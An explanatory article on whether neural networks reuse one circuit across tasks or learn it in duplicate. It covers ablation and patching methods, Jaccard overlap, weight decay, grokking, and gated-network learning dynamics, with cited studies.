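# When neural networks reuse one circuit for several tasks and when they duplicate it

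## What counts as reusing a circuit

In artificial neural networks, circuit reuse means that one set of weights carries out the same computation for two or more tasks. Duplication means that the network learns the computation separately for each task, in separate weights. A task is a set of inputs with a rule for the right output, such as adding two numbers or naming the month six months after August. August is the eighth month, so adding 6 gives 14, and subtracting 12 gives 2, which is February. A language model that answers both questions correctly may use one adder for both tasks or a separate adder for each, and its answers look the same in either case.

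If a network uses the same addition circuit for sums and date calculations, a fault in that circuit impairs both tasks, and repairing it fixes both. If each task has its own circuit, an engineer can repair the one for sums without correcting the errors in dates. Finding out which arrangement a network has requires examining its internals.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The number it outputs is called its activation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, after which they stay fixed, while activations change with every input. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) emphasize this difference between weights and activations. Two tasks can send signals through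 the same neuron along different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than pass the signals along.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a long vector for each token, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It scores the tokens so far for relevance and copies over a weighted mix of the information in their vectors. An MLP block is a large set of neurons that processes each position separately, transforming the information already there.

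Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the residual stream and do not overwrite it. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier heads and blocks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A head in layer 20 can read what a block added in layer 3, regardless of the layers in between. It usually reads a feature, which is a property of the input, such as "the sum is 14", that the network represents, most often as a direction in the space of activations.

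### How ablation and patching find a circuit

A circuit is a small set of connected components that causes the network's behaviour on a task. The word "component" can refer to units of different sizes. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts single MLP neurons.

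Ablation is the bluntest way to find the components that matter. A researcher switches a component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checks which tasks the network then does worse. If accuracy on addition falls sharply, the network needed that component for addition. Removing any component reduces a network's capacity somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and mix of heads and blocks.

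Patching is more precise because it replaces an activation with a meaningful one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. In the first two, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "6 + 8 =", and a corrupted one, such as "6 + 3 =", and stores every activation. In the third, the model runs on one of the prompts, but one component receives its activation from the other, and everything downstream computes as normal. For example, a single MLP block might receive its "6 + 3 =" activation while the model runs on "6 + 8 =". If the answer moves from 14 toward 9, it depends on something the block carries.

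Putting corrupted values into a clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary. Putting clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to bring the right answer back. Either way the result is a number. Barez and colleagues define the importance of a set of components *S* on input *x* as

*s*(*S*, *x*) = *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run),

where *M* is some measure of performance, often the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer. Path patching applies the same subtraction to one connection between two components. Automated methods go through the connections one by one, or estimate all their effects at once from gradients, and keep those that score above a threshold. The circuit is whatever remains, so it depends partly on where the researcher sets the threshold. It is rarely the whole story either: Barez and colleagues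 put the share of behaviour that a circuit typically explains at 60 to 80%.

### One adder or two

In a network that reuses its adder, early components process the question about August by turning "August" into 8. The adder takes 6 and 8 and writes 14 into the residual stream, and later components turn 14 into February. The network uses the same adder for the prompt "6 + 8 =" and prints 14.

If both tasks share one adder, ablating it should ruin both. Patching the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about two months after April should change the answer from June to February. Patching the other way, from the question about August into "3 + 4 =", should make the model print 14. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran both patching experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the results favour a single adder.

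Successful patching shows that two tasks represent the sum in the same form, but not that the same circuit computes it. Two separate adders might both write 14 into the residual stream in that form, and then the output of one would work in place of the other's. To claim reuse, a researcher also needs evidence from inside the adder that the same neurons and weights produce the sum in both tasks.

In a network that duplicates its addition circuit, one set of weights adds plain numbers and another adds months. Ablating the number adder makes the network fail at 6 + 8 but still answer that six months after August is February, and ablating the month adder does the opposite. This counts as duplication only if both sets perform the same computation. A network could also reach February by stepping around a circle of twelve months from August, without ever forming the number 14. Its month circuit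 would then be a different mechanism rather than a copy of the number adder.

Suppose the two adders sit in the same MLP block, with a few hundred neurons for numbers and a few hundred others for months. A researcher who counts whole blocks will list that block in both circuits. The circuits then overlap without any reuse, because overlap is the share of components that two circuits have in common, regardless of what those components do in each. Overlap can also come from components that nearly every task needs, such as a head that carries information to the end of the prompt. Li and Subramani warn against mistaking such a component for a shared algorithm.

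A network is redundant when several of its parts can do the same job within a single task, such as completing "6 + 8 =", so that one can cover for another. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, which should continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to writing the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three lowers the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

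If a backup takes over when the shared adder is ablated, neither task suffers, and the test misses a real case of reuse. But backups may not account for all of the apparent recovery. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces part of it to counterweights, components that already push against the answer in the intact model. When ablation removes what they were pushing against, they push less, so the damage looks smaller than it was.

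Modularity, the division of a network into parts with distinct functions, is easily confused with reuse, partly because of terminology. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) points out that AI research has no settled definition of a module, and that some authors mean a specialised part while others also assume that the part repeats. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, test for modularity using double dissociation, a method from neuroscience. Damaging one part must impair one function and spare the other, and damaging a second part must do the reverse.

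A network can be modular without reusing anything. For example, a network that must output both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* could have a separate module for each sum, and so have learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues therefore treat specialisation and reuse as two properties. A network specialises if it uses different modules for very different functions, and it reuses if it uses the same module whenever the same function comes up.

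A module can also be a set of directions in activation space, each spread across many neurons. Saha and colleagues studied small recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks, in which most neurons take part in every task. For one pair of tasks, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 when they ablated sets of neurons and 0.47 when they ablated directions.

In superposition, a network stores more features or computations than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. This causes interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of any overlapping feature that is active at the same time. If features are rarely active, this causes little error. In the paper's smallest example, two features share one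 dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition, because features with orthogonal directions can also share a neuron when those directions don't line up with single neurons. With superposition, the number adder and the month adder could lie across the same neurons, because the model seldom uses both at the same position in a text. Each of those neurons would then belong to both circuits, and ablating them would hurt both tasks, even though the network had learned addition separately for each task.

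### Putting a number on overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union. It divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The Jaccard index is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number of distinct components across both. It runs from 0 for disjoint circuits to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the addition circuit has six components, and the months circuit has those same six plus four more that turn month names into numbers and back. The index is 6/10, or 0.6, even though the months circuit reuses the whole adder, because the months task needs extra steps. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit. Here that gives 6/6 = 1, so the smaller circuit lies wholly inside the larger one.

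If the months task instead had its own adder, and three of the six addition components were the number adder, the circuits would share only the other three components out of thirteen in total, and the index would drop to about 0.23. In a real example, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium that both involve picking one word out of several candidates. They counted 25 attention heads in both circuits, four only in the first and three only in the second, for an index of 25/32, or 78%.

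*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) counts shared connections instead of shared components. It also tests function by keeping only the connections in task B's circuit intact, patching every other connection with corrupted values, and measuring how well the model still performs task A. Two circuits can do well on this test even if they have few connections in common, and the test comes closer to the definition of reuse than any count does.

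### How finely to describe a task

A claim that a network reuses a circuit is meaningful only relative to a list of tasks. If "arithmetic" is one task that covers both 6 + 8 and the question about August, then an adder common to both is just the arithmetic circuit, and it isn't being reused. If each prompt is its own task, then any network that has learned addition as a rule reuses its adder thousands of times. Neither way of dividing the tasks is wrong, but a claim of reuse is more impressive when the researcher listed the tasks before looking at the circuits.

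The months question also has three steps: turning August into 8, adding 6, and turning 14 into February. Only the middle step could share a circuit with plain addition, so whether the network reuses a circuit may depend on the step.

Familiar task names can also be too coarse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracts circuits for variants of the same task that differ in, for example, syntax or complexity, and compares the circuits' highest-ranked connections. The average Jaccard index within each group of variants lies between 0.30 and 0.66. A score of 0.5 between two differently named tasks is therefore easier to interpret alongside the scores for versions of one task. But low scores within a task need not mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for copying common and rare words differed in their connections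 but did the same computation.

### Three views of what training produces

A network with one adder and a network with two both get every answer right, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to find some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. One source of this bias is weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights and so favours solutions with small ones. Another may be how far training moves a network from its random start. The network's internal features change substantially in what is called the rich regime and stay close to where they began in the lazy regime.

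One view is that training pushes networks toward a single copy of a circuit, because one addition circuit, for example, uses less total weight than two and improves with training on both tasks. If so, duplicates should be temporary, or a sign that the tasks differ more than they appear to.

Another view is that duplication is the default, because training adjusts whatever weights already connect a task's inputs to its outputs and has no mechanism for finding an existing addition circuit elsewhere in the network. On this view, circuits are shared only when something causes it, such as inputs that arrive in the same form or an architecture that forces both tasks through the same weights.

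The remaining view is that much of the measured overlap between circuits is not evidence of reuse, because large general-purpose components appear in the circuits of tasks that have little in common. Its proponents want evidence from intervening on the computation itself before they accept that two tasks share it.

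## The case for sharing from the size of the weights

The claim that training pushes networks toward a single copy of a circuit rests on four premises:

1. A second copy costs something.
2. Training responds to that cost.
3. A path leads from two copies to one, through small changes to the weights that do not make the network worse along the way.
4. Both tasks can reach the same place in the network, so that a question about months can use the adder for plain numbers.

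If the premises about weight size, response or access fail, a network can end up with two adders even though one would do. The path matters only if the network has already learned two copies.

Weight decay is a good test of the premises about penalty and response, because it explicitly penalises every weight. In its textbook form, it adds a multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the error that training minimises.

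### What a second neuron costs

In a network with one layer of neurons between input and output, each neuron has incoming weights *w* and outgoing weights *v*. The neuron is a ReLU, which passes on positive totals and outputs zero for negative ones. Doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can change the penalty, ‖*w*‖² + ‖*v*‖². Among such rescalings, the penalty is smallest when *w* and *v* have equal length, where it equals 2‖*w*‖‖*v*‖.

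Now let each neuron feed two outputs, one per task. Write *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the strengths with which it drives them, meaning the length of *w* times the outgoing weight to each output. The cost of the whole network is then

2 Σ √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²),

summed over the neurons. Statisticians call this penalty a group lasso. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derived it for networks that learn two tasks at once. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, reached the same penalty for any number of outputs.

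Suppose two tasks use the same feature of the same input, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 4. If one neuron serves both tasks, the smallest possible sum of its squared weights is 2 × √(9 + 16) = 10. If each task has its own neuron, the smallest possible sum for the two neurons is 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 14, because the network has to store the same incoming weights twice.

Shenouda and colleagues proved that if two neurons have nearly the same incoming weights and feed different outputs, merging them slightly changes the network's answers but still lowers the sum of the error and the weight decay penalty. How similar the neurons must be depends on the data and the strength of the weight decay.

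They also tested the prediction by training networks with 150 neurons to reproduce the three outputs of a five-neuron network on 50 data points. After two million training steps, the network trained with weight decay had five active neurons, all shared by the three outputs, while the network trained without it had 130 active neurons. So weight decay can lead to the shared solution, at least on a tiny problem with very long training.

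However, the total penalty stays the same if we split the shared neuron above into two identical halves. Each half has strengths 1.5 and 2, so its penalty is 2 × 2.5 = 5, and the total is still 10. With a single hidden layer, weight decay therefore discourages neurons that specialise by task but not redundant neurons that serve both tasks.

Shared neurons do not always mean a shared computation, either. In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) studied networks that take a single number as input and fit several tasks on the same data points with the smallest possible weights. They proved that the solution almost always joins each task's points with straight lines. For *N* points it can do this with *N* − 1 neurons, all of which contribute to every output, however unrelated the tasks are. Each neuron supplies a bend in the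 line, and each task uses the bends in its own proportions, so the tasks share building blocks without sharing anything that corresponds to a common adder.

### When inputs and outputs differ

In all these results the tasks share their inputs, but tasks on months and plain numbers do not, because "August" and "8" are different tokens, as are "February" and "14". To see what difference this makes, suppose each task has one input and one output of its own and needs a connection of strength 1 between them.

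Two separate neurons, one for each task, each have one incoming and one outgoing weight of 1, for a total weight penalty of 4. One neuron for both tasks needs two incoming and two outgoing weights of 1, so its penalty is also 4. Sharing doesn't reduce the penalty here because no weight serves both tasks. It also makes the tasks interfere, because the neuron passes each task's input to both outputs, so a question about months would also push up an answer to the sum.

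The saving returns once the network is deep enough for a weight to lie between the two ends. Suppose each task's signal must pass through three weights in a row whose product is 1. Two separate paths contain six weights of 1 and cost 6. If the tasks share the middle weight *b* and keep their own first weight *a* and last weight *c*, the cost is

2*a*² + *b*² + 2*c*², with *abc* = 1.

The sum is smallest when its three terms are equal, at 3 × ∛4, or about 4.76. Sharing a longer stretch reduces the sum more. With eight shared weights in a row between the same two ends, it is about 11.5, compared with 20 for separate paths.

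But those sums leave out the weights needed to keep the tasks apart. In a shared circuit, a signal from either task reaches both outputs, so the network needs some way to suppress the wrong one, such as neurons that detect whether the question is about months. In the example with three weights in a row, sharing lowers the total only if the weights of those neurons add less than the 1.24 it saves. Sharing a real adder with many neurons would save more, and a language model may have to keep track of what kind of question it is answering anyway. A second copy does add to the total, but whether sharing makes the total smaller depends on how much of the computation the tasks have in common and how hard they are to keep apart.

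### Finetuning with features that already exist

Language models are usually pretrained on a large body of text, then finetuned on narrower tasks. Finetuning changes the penalties on different solutions because it starts from the pretrained weights. Lippl and Lindsey derived the penalty for a simple linear network in which each input feature has its own path of two weights to the output. Even without explicit weight decay, gradient descent finds the solution that minimizes this penalty, which depends on the pretrained weights.

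In their formula, the penalty for using a feature at strength 1 is about 0.1 if the feature had strength 10 after pretraining, and about 13 if it had strength 0.001. Finetuning therefore uses strong pretrained features where possible and adds few new ones.

This preference for old features trades off against sparsity, the preference for using few features. Lippl and Lindsey proved that the tradeoff is exact. If the penalty grows locally as the *p*th power of a feature's strength in the new task, it falls as the (*p* − 1)th power of that feature's strength after pretraining. At *p* = 1, the network uses few features but has no preference for old ones. At *p* = 2, it strongly favors old features but spreads its weight over many of them. For values in between, it selects a small subset of the pretrained features, a behavior Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection.

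They tested the theory by using one network (the teacher) to generate the data for another (the student), so they knew which features the two tasks shared. In one test, each task used 40 features, 20 or 30 of which were shared. Students that finetuned all their weights did better on new examples than both students that learned only the second task and students that kept the pretrained features fixed and learned only how to combine them. This is consistent with the network reusing the shared features and learning the rest.

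When the two tasks' features were similar but not identical, with directions at a cosine similarity of 0.9 (about 26 degrees apart), finetuning still helped, but learning both tasks at once helped only when examples were scarce. This is because joint training gives such features entirely separate neurons. The group lasso favors merging neurons only when they are nearly the same, and 26 degrees was evidently too far apart. A circuit may therefore be easier to reuse when it is learned first and adapted later than when it is learned alongside a similar one.

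In image classifiers the pattern was less regular. The networks first learned 98 categories of images and were then finetuned to distinguish two new ones. A convolutional network (ResNet-18) showed nested feature selection only after Lippl and Lindsey shrank its weights between the two stages, while a vision transformer showed it without rescaling. The evidence for nested feature selection was that after finetuning, the activations had fewer dimensions, nearly all inherited from pretraining. This shows that features from pretraining survived, but not that both tasks use the same circuit.

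### Circuit efficiency and grokking

Weight decay is also part of a well-tested account of how one circuit replaces another. In 2021, Power and colleagues reported that small networks learning arithmetic can reach perfect accuracy on their training examples, do badly on unseen ones for a long time, and then become almost perfect on those too. This delayed jump is called grokking.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attributed grokking to competition between a circuit that memorises the training answers and one that computes them. The computing circuit forms more slowly but is more efficient, meaning it needs smaller weights to give the right answer the same score. Once it exists, moving weight to it lowers the penalty on large weights without raising the error, so the memorising circuit fades.

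A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, while the computing circuit should not. Varma and colleagues confirmed both trends in one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They also predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if it trained further on a small enough part of the data. It did, and the strength of the weight decay did not change the dataset size at which it switched, as their theory implied. Near that size, the two circuits can coexist: at least six of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy on unseen examples.

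A shared adder resembles the computing circuit in grokking, because each further task that uses it adds little weight, while each separate adder adds a whole circuit. But the two circuits in grokking do the same task, and either gives the right answer on the training examples, so weight can shift gradually from one to the other. An adder for numbers cannot take over from an adder for months until the network can pass questions about months to it, however efficient sharing would be.

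Varma and colleagues also worked out when only one of several competing circuits survives. Suppose the circuits give identical outputs on the training data, and that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by *c* multiplies its output by *c* to the power κ (roughly the number of layers it spans). If κ is at least 2, the solution with the lowest weight-decay penalty gives no weight to any circuit that is less efficient than the best. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some weight. This fits the arithmetic above, where splitting a neuron with one layer of weights on either side (κ = 2) left the penalty unchanged. Splitting a path of three weights into two copies that each give half the output raises the penalty by 26%. In deeper circuits, weight decay therefore acts against redundant copies too.

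Networks can grok without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this is a gap in the theory. They suspect that gradient descent has a bias similar to that of weight decay. If so, the case for sharing does not depend on weight decay alone, but the size of gradient descent's bias is unknown.

Later work raised a different problem, caused by the normalisation layers that many transformers now use to rescale activations to a standard size. If such a layer directly follows a weight matrix, scaling the matrix up or down doesn't change the network's answers. Li (2026) points out in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* that weight decay then changes only the matrix's overall size, not its direction. Once the network has memorised its training data and the error gradients vanish, decaying that matrix no longer affects what the network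 computes.

Li trained small transformers with this kind of normalisation on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the possible sums. With ordinary weight decay, accuracy on unseen sums was still below 50% after 3,000 steps. With a penalty that removes a matrix's weakest directions, accuracy passed 95% in that time. Ordinary decay also worked when it was strong and the network saw more of the data. The experiments are preliminary, without repeated runs to rule out chance, and 3,000 steps is a short run for studying delayed generalisation. Still, they show that the link between small weights and efficient circuits depends on the architecture.

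### Weight decay in large models

Large language models differ from the networks covered by the theorems in optimiser, architecture and length of training. Each difference makes the tendency to share circuits weaker or less certain.

Of the 28 high-scoring language models that *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists, all those whose developers disclosed an optimiser used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. For plain gradient descent, penalising squared weights and steadily shrinking the weights come to the same thing. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam they do not, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) explains. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients are. If the penalty is part of the error, Adam divides the shrinkage as well, and weights with large gradients shrink less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out how AdamW avoids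 this by shrinking the weights in a separate term:

new weight = old weight − η*u* − ηλ × old weight.

Here η is the learning rate, *u* is Adam's rescaled gradient, and λ is the strength of the decay, typically 0.1.

This shrinks all weights at the same rate, but it no longer minimises the error plus a penalty on squared weights. If training converged, *u* would equal −λ times the weight. Since *u* seldom goes far beyond 1 in size, no weight could be much larger than 1/λ, or 10. Xie and Li called this "ℓ∞-norm constrained optimization" in the title of a 2024 paper. It limits the largest weight and not the total, so it would not penalise a second adder built from weights under the limit. Real training stops long before it converges, and until then AdamW pulls every weight toward zero, but the group lasso no longer describes the solution that training is approaching.

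Training with Muon is further from the conditions the theorems assume, because Muon adjusts each update to be about equally strong in every direction of the weight matrix. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that frontier training is now shifting from AdamW to Muon.

Normalisation matters at scale too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) cites earlier research which found that weight decay in normalised networks often works by setting the typical size of the weights and how far each training step rotates them, rather than by limiting the network's capacity. Some newer methods drop weight decay and hold each weight matrix at a fixed size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) proves that adding weight decay to such a method has no effect to first order.

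If each matrix's total squared weight is fixed, the network's total is the same with one adder as with two. A second adder still uses part of its matrix's fixed total, leaving less for other features. But this pressure to share comes from errors on the training data, and it is weak if the matrix has spare capacity.

Normalisation does not cancel the effect of weight decay everywhere. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) notes that practical transformers are not strictly invariant to the scale of their weights. For instance, an MLP block usually adds its output to the residual stream without normalising it first, so the size of that output relative to the rest of the stream affects what the network computes.

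The best evidence that weight decay still shapes what large models compute comes from attention. A head multiplies its query matrix by its key matrix to score tokens, and its value matrix by an output matrix to copy information. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) proved in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that penalising the squared weights of two multiplied matrices amounts to penalising the sum of their product's singular values, which are the strengths of the independent directions in which the product acts. In a simplified linear network, a penalty of strength λ removes every direction weaker than λ, whereas the same penalty on a single matrix would only shrink every direction by the same proportion.

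The effect appears long before training converges. Kobayashi and colleagues extended the result to the kind of weight decay AdamW uses, and found signs of the effect in the weights of Meta's Llama 2. Li's result does not contradict theirs, because the normalisation Li studied comes between the query and key matrices, so the attention scores no longer depend only on the product of those matrices.

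A head that acts in fewer directions has less room for task-specific features, so tasks might end up sharing the features that remain. Having fewer directions might also just make the model worse, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that it can harm language modelling.

Training length is the remaining difference. Language models see most of their text only about once, so they have little chance to overfit and less need for a penalty on complexity. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps and found that weight decay lowered the final training error. When they trained the model without decay, but adjusted the learning rate so that its ratio to the size of the weights matched the first run, the error followed the same curve throughout. They conclude that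 in this setting weight decay acts as a change in the learning rate and does not regularise the model. This is strong evidence about how weight decay affects error, but weaker evidence about its effect on circuits, because a model could duplicate a circuit without changing its error.

Under that experiment's settings, with λ at 0.1, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to about a fifth of its size over the whole run, and a signal passing through two such weights would shrink to less than 4% of its original strength. Weight decay can therefore remove a circuit that no task uses. But when two adders each serve their own task, gradients keep restoring what decay removes from both.

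Even after many passes through the data, training can stop well short of the network with the smallest total squared weight. Shenouda and colleagues trained an image classifier, AlexNet, with weight decay, then solved for outgoing weights that lowered this total while keeping each layer's output nearly the same. In the last of the three layers they compressed, 555 of the 4,096 neurons were enough. Compressing all three cut the model's total squared weight by 16%, while its accuracy stayed at about 72%. In another classifier, VGG-19, they cut one layer from 512 neurons to 99 but reduced the total squared weight by only 0.2%. The surplus neurons there added almost nothing to the total, so weight decay exerted little pressure to remove them.

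Stronger weight decay might encourage more sharing. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay. Models with more than the usual 0.1 learned new tasks better in finetuning, even in some cases where they were worse at predicting text beforehand. Stronger decay could have this effect by producing circuits that are easier to reuse, but Han and colleagues did not test for shared circuits. They suggest other explanations: features that are easier to separate, changes in the attention matrices, and less overfitting.

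## The case for sharing from the speed of learning

Training might favour shared circuits even without a penalty on weights. Each example adjusts only the weights that its signal passes through, so a circuit that serves ten tasks learns from the examples of all ten, while a circuit that serves one task learns only from that task's examples. If the shared circuit becomes accurate first, it removes the errors that would have trained the separate circuits.

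In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked this argument out exactly for the gated deep linear network, a simplified type of neural network. Its neurons only add up their weighted inputs, and gates switch neurons or connections on and off for each example. With the gates fixed, the network is linear, so a few equations can describe how it learns. Because different examples open different gates, the network can still compute nonlinear functions.

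### Counting the routes

The network has *M* input domains and *M* output domains. In the addition example, the domains might be plain numbers, months and days of the week. Each input domain has its own weights into a first hidden layer. A single weight matrix connects that layer to a second hidden layer, and each output domain has its own weights out of the second layer. Any input domain can be paired with any output domain, so there are *M*² routes, and each route is a task. Every route has the same mapping to learn, apart from the domains at its two ends. During training, each input domain appears with only *K* of the *M* output domains, so the network trains on *KM* routes.

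Suppose these routes come up equally often. The weights of one input domain are used in *K* of the *KM* routes, so they are active in 1/*M* of the examples. The same is true of the weights of one output domain. The middle matrix is active in every example.

Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting weights, the network learns each independent pattern in the data separately, according to two equations:

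τ d*B*₁/d*t* = (1/*M*) *B*₁*B*₂ (*S* − *B*₁²*B*₂*D*)

τ d*B*₂/d*t* = *B*₁² (*S* − *B*₁²*B*₂*D*)

Here *B*₁ is the strength with which the input and output weights each carry the pattern, and *B*₂ is the strength of the middle matrix. *S* measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs in the data, *D* measures how much the inputs vary along it, and τ sets the overall speed. The bracket is the remaining error, and all learning stops when it reaches zero, which happens when *B*₁²*B*₂ equals *S*/*D*. The terms before the bracket are the strengths of the other weights on the path, so a weight learns slowly while those weights are weak. The factor 1/*M* appears only in the first equation because the outer weights are inactive in most examples.

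The equations imply that *MB*₁² and *B*₂² always grow by the same amount. If all weights start near zero, the middle matrix therefore ends up √*M* times as strong as the outer ones. These proportions also minimise the total squared weight, as in the earlier example of two tasks that share a middle weight, where the minimum came when the middle weight was √2 times the outer ones. So training from small weights can reach the balance that weight decay favours without any weight decay.

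Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with *M* = 7 and *K* = 4, so it trained on 28 of 49 routes. Each domain had four items, and the network had to produce seven features for each item. After training, it was also perfect on the 21 routes it had never seen. Its first hidden layer represented each item the same way whichever domain it came from, even for pairs of input domains that had never trained with the same output domain. To handle a new route, the network only had to translate the item into this common code and then into the output domain, and it had learned both steps on other routes.

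### The race between shared and separate pathways

The network could have reached the same training error without this sharing, by using different parts of the middle layer for different routes. To see why this didn't happen, Saxe and colleagues compared networks that were trained on all *M*² routes but differed in the number of routes, *P*, running through each hidden pathway. The outer weights learn at a rate proportional to √*P*/*M*², and the middle weights at a rate proportional to *P*/*M*².

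With ten domains on each side, a pathway that serves a single route learns at a rate of 1/100 in every layer, while one that serves all 100 routes learns at 1/10 in its outer layers and at 1 in the middle. At equal weights, the shared middle layer therefore learns a hundred times as fast as a separate one. If one network contains both kinds of pathway, they all learn from the same remaining error, and this competition is the race in the paper's title. Once the shared pathway has removed the error, the others stop growing, however little they have learned.

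The advantage of sharing depends on how many routes the network trains on. If each input domain is paired with only one output domain, its input weights get the same amount of training with or without sharing, and only the middle layer learns faster. In simulations with ten domains, the network reliably learned the shared solution only when it trained on at least about 40% of the routes. With fewer, it did well on the trained routes and badly on the rest.

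The threshold was about the same with real images. Saxe and colleagues took two standard sets of small images, rotated the inputs differently for each input domain, and permuted the correct outputs differently for each output domain. This gave 1,600 tasks for one set and 10,000 for the other. For both sets, accuracy was nearly as high on untrained routes as on trained ones once training covered about 40% of all routes.

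Large initial weights removed the effect. The networks still learned all the trained routes but failed on the untrained ones. Their random initial connections already provided enough features to solve the trained tasks, so training hardly changed those connections, and each input domain kept its own random code. The race therefore describes learning in the rich regime, but not in this lazy regime.

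A bigger limitation is that Saxe and colleagues specified which pathways were open for each example. A question about months would automatically reach the shared layer, and only the month outputs would be on. A language model has to learn this gating during training, and the earlier calculations showed that keeping tasks apart can add as much to the weight decay penalty as sharing removes. The theory explains why the shared pathway learns fastest once every task has access to it, but not how the tasks get access.

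Some evidence suggests that gated networks can stand in for ordinary ones. A ReLU neuron is a kind of gate, open only when its total input is positive. On the exclusive-or task, which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on, the error of a gated network fell along nearly the same curve as that of a ReLU network trained from small weights. This supports the equations as a description of ReLU learning. But the gates that produced the match gave each of the four possible examples its own pathway, so the result doesn't show a ReLU network finding a shared solution. Saxe and colleagues leave how a network could infer the best gates to future research.

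### Pope's hypothesis about general circuits

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, made a similar but informal argument that gradient descent in ordinary networks is biased toward general circuits because more training examples reinforce them. Pope calls a circuit general if it correctly predicts many training examples, whether or not it works on new ones.

Suppose a transformer has to memorise two examples. It could use a separate attention head for each, or one head that recognises either example and produces the matching answer. The shared head would be reinforced twice as often as either separate head. It should also last better, because networks tend to lose abilities that training isn't exercising, and a head that handles only one example goes unused during training on all the others. Pope therefore expects narrow circuits to form first, since they are easier to learn, and general circuits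 to replace them later.

The two-head example supports sharing less strongly than it appears to. An update to a weight matrix changes what the matrix does to the current input and to inputs that resemble it. If the two examples have unrelated directions in activation space, training on one barely helps with the other. The single head then contains two separate lookups, and the network learns neither one faster because they share a head. Sharing speeds up learning only when the tasks push the same weights in the same direction. This happens in the middle layer of Saxe and colleagues' network, once items from every domain arrive there in the same form.

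Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, base their account of language models on this agreement between updates. They propose that shared gradients lead to shared solutions, which generalise because they are shared, and report that the idea helps explain how circuits emerge during training. Agreement between updates is a better candidate than Pope's count of examples for what drives a race between circuits, because it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand where one circuit ends and the next begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that drawing this boundary is the hard part of any theory in which circuits compete for survival. The predictions of such a theory vary greatly with what counts as a circuit.

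Pope's evidence came from grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising. Pope argued that the memorising circuits merge into slightly more general ones, which merge again until one circuit computes the answer. Pope interpreted brief spikes in the loss curves as mergers, but had no firm explanation for why a merger would make the error jump.

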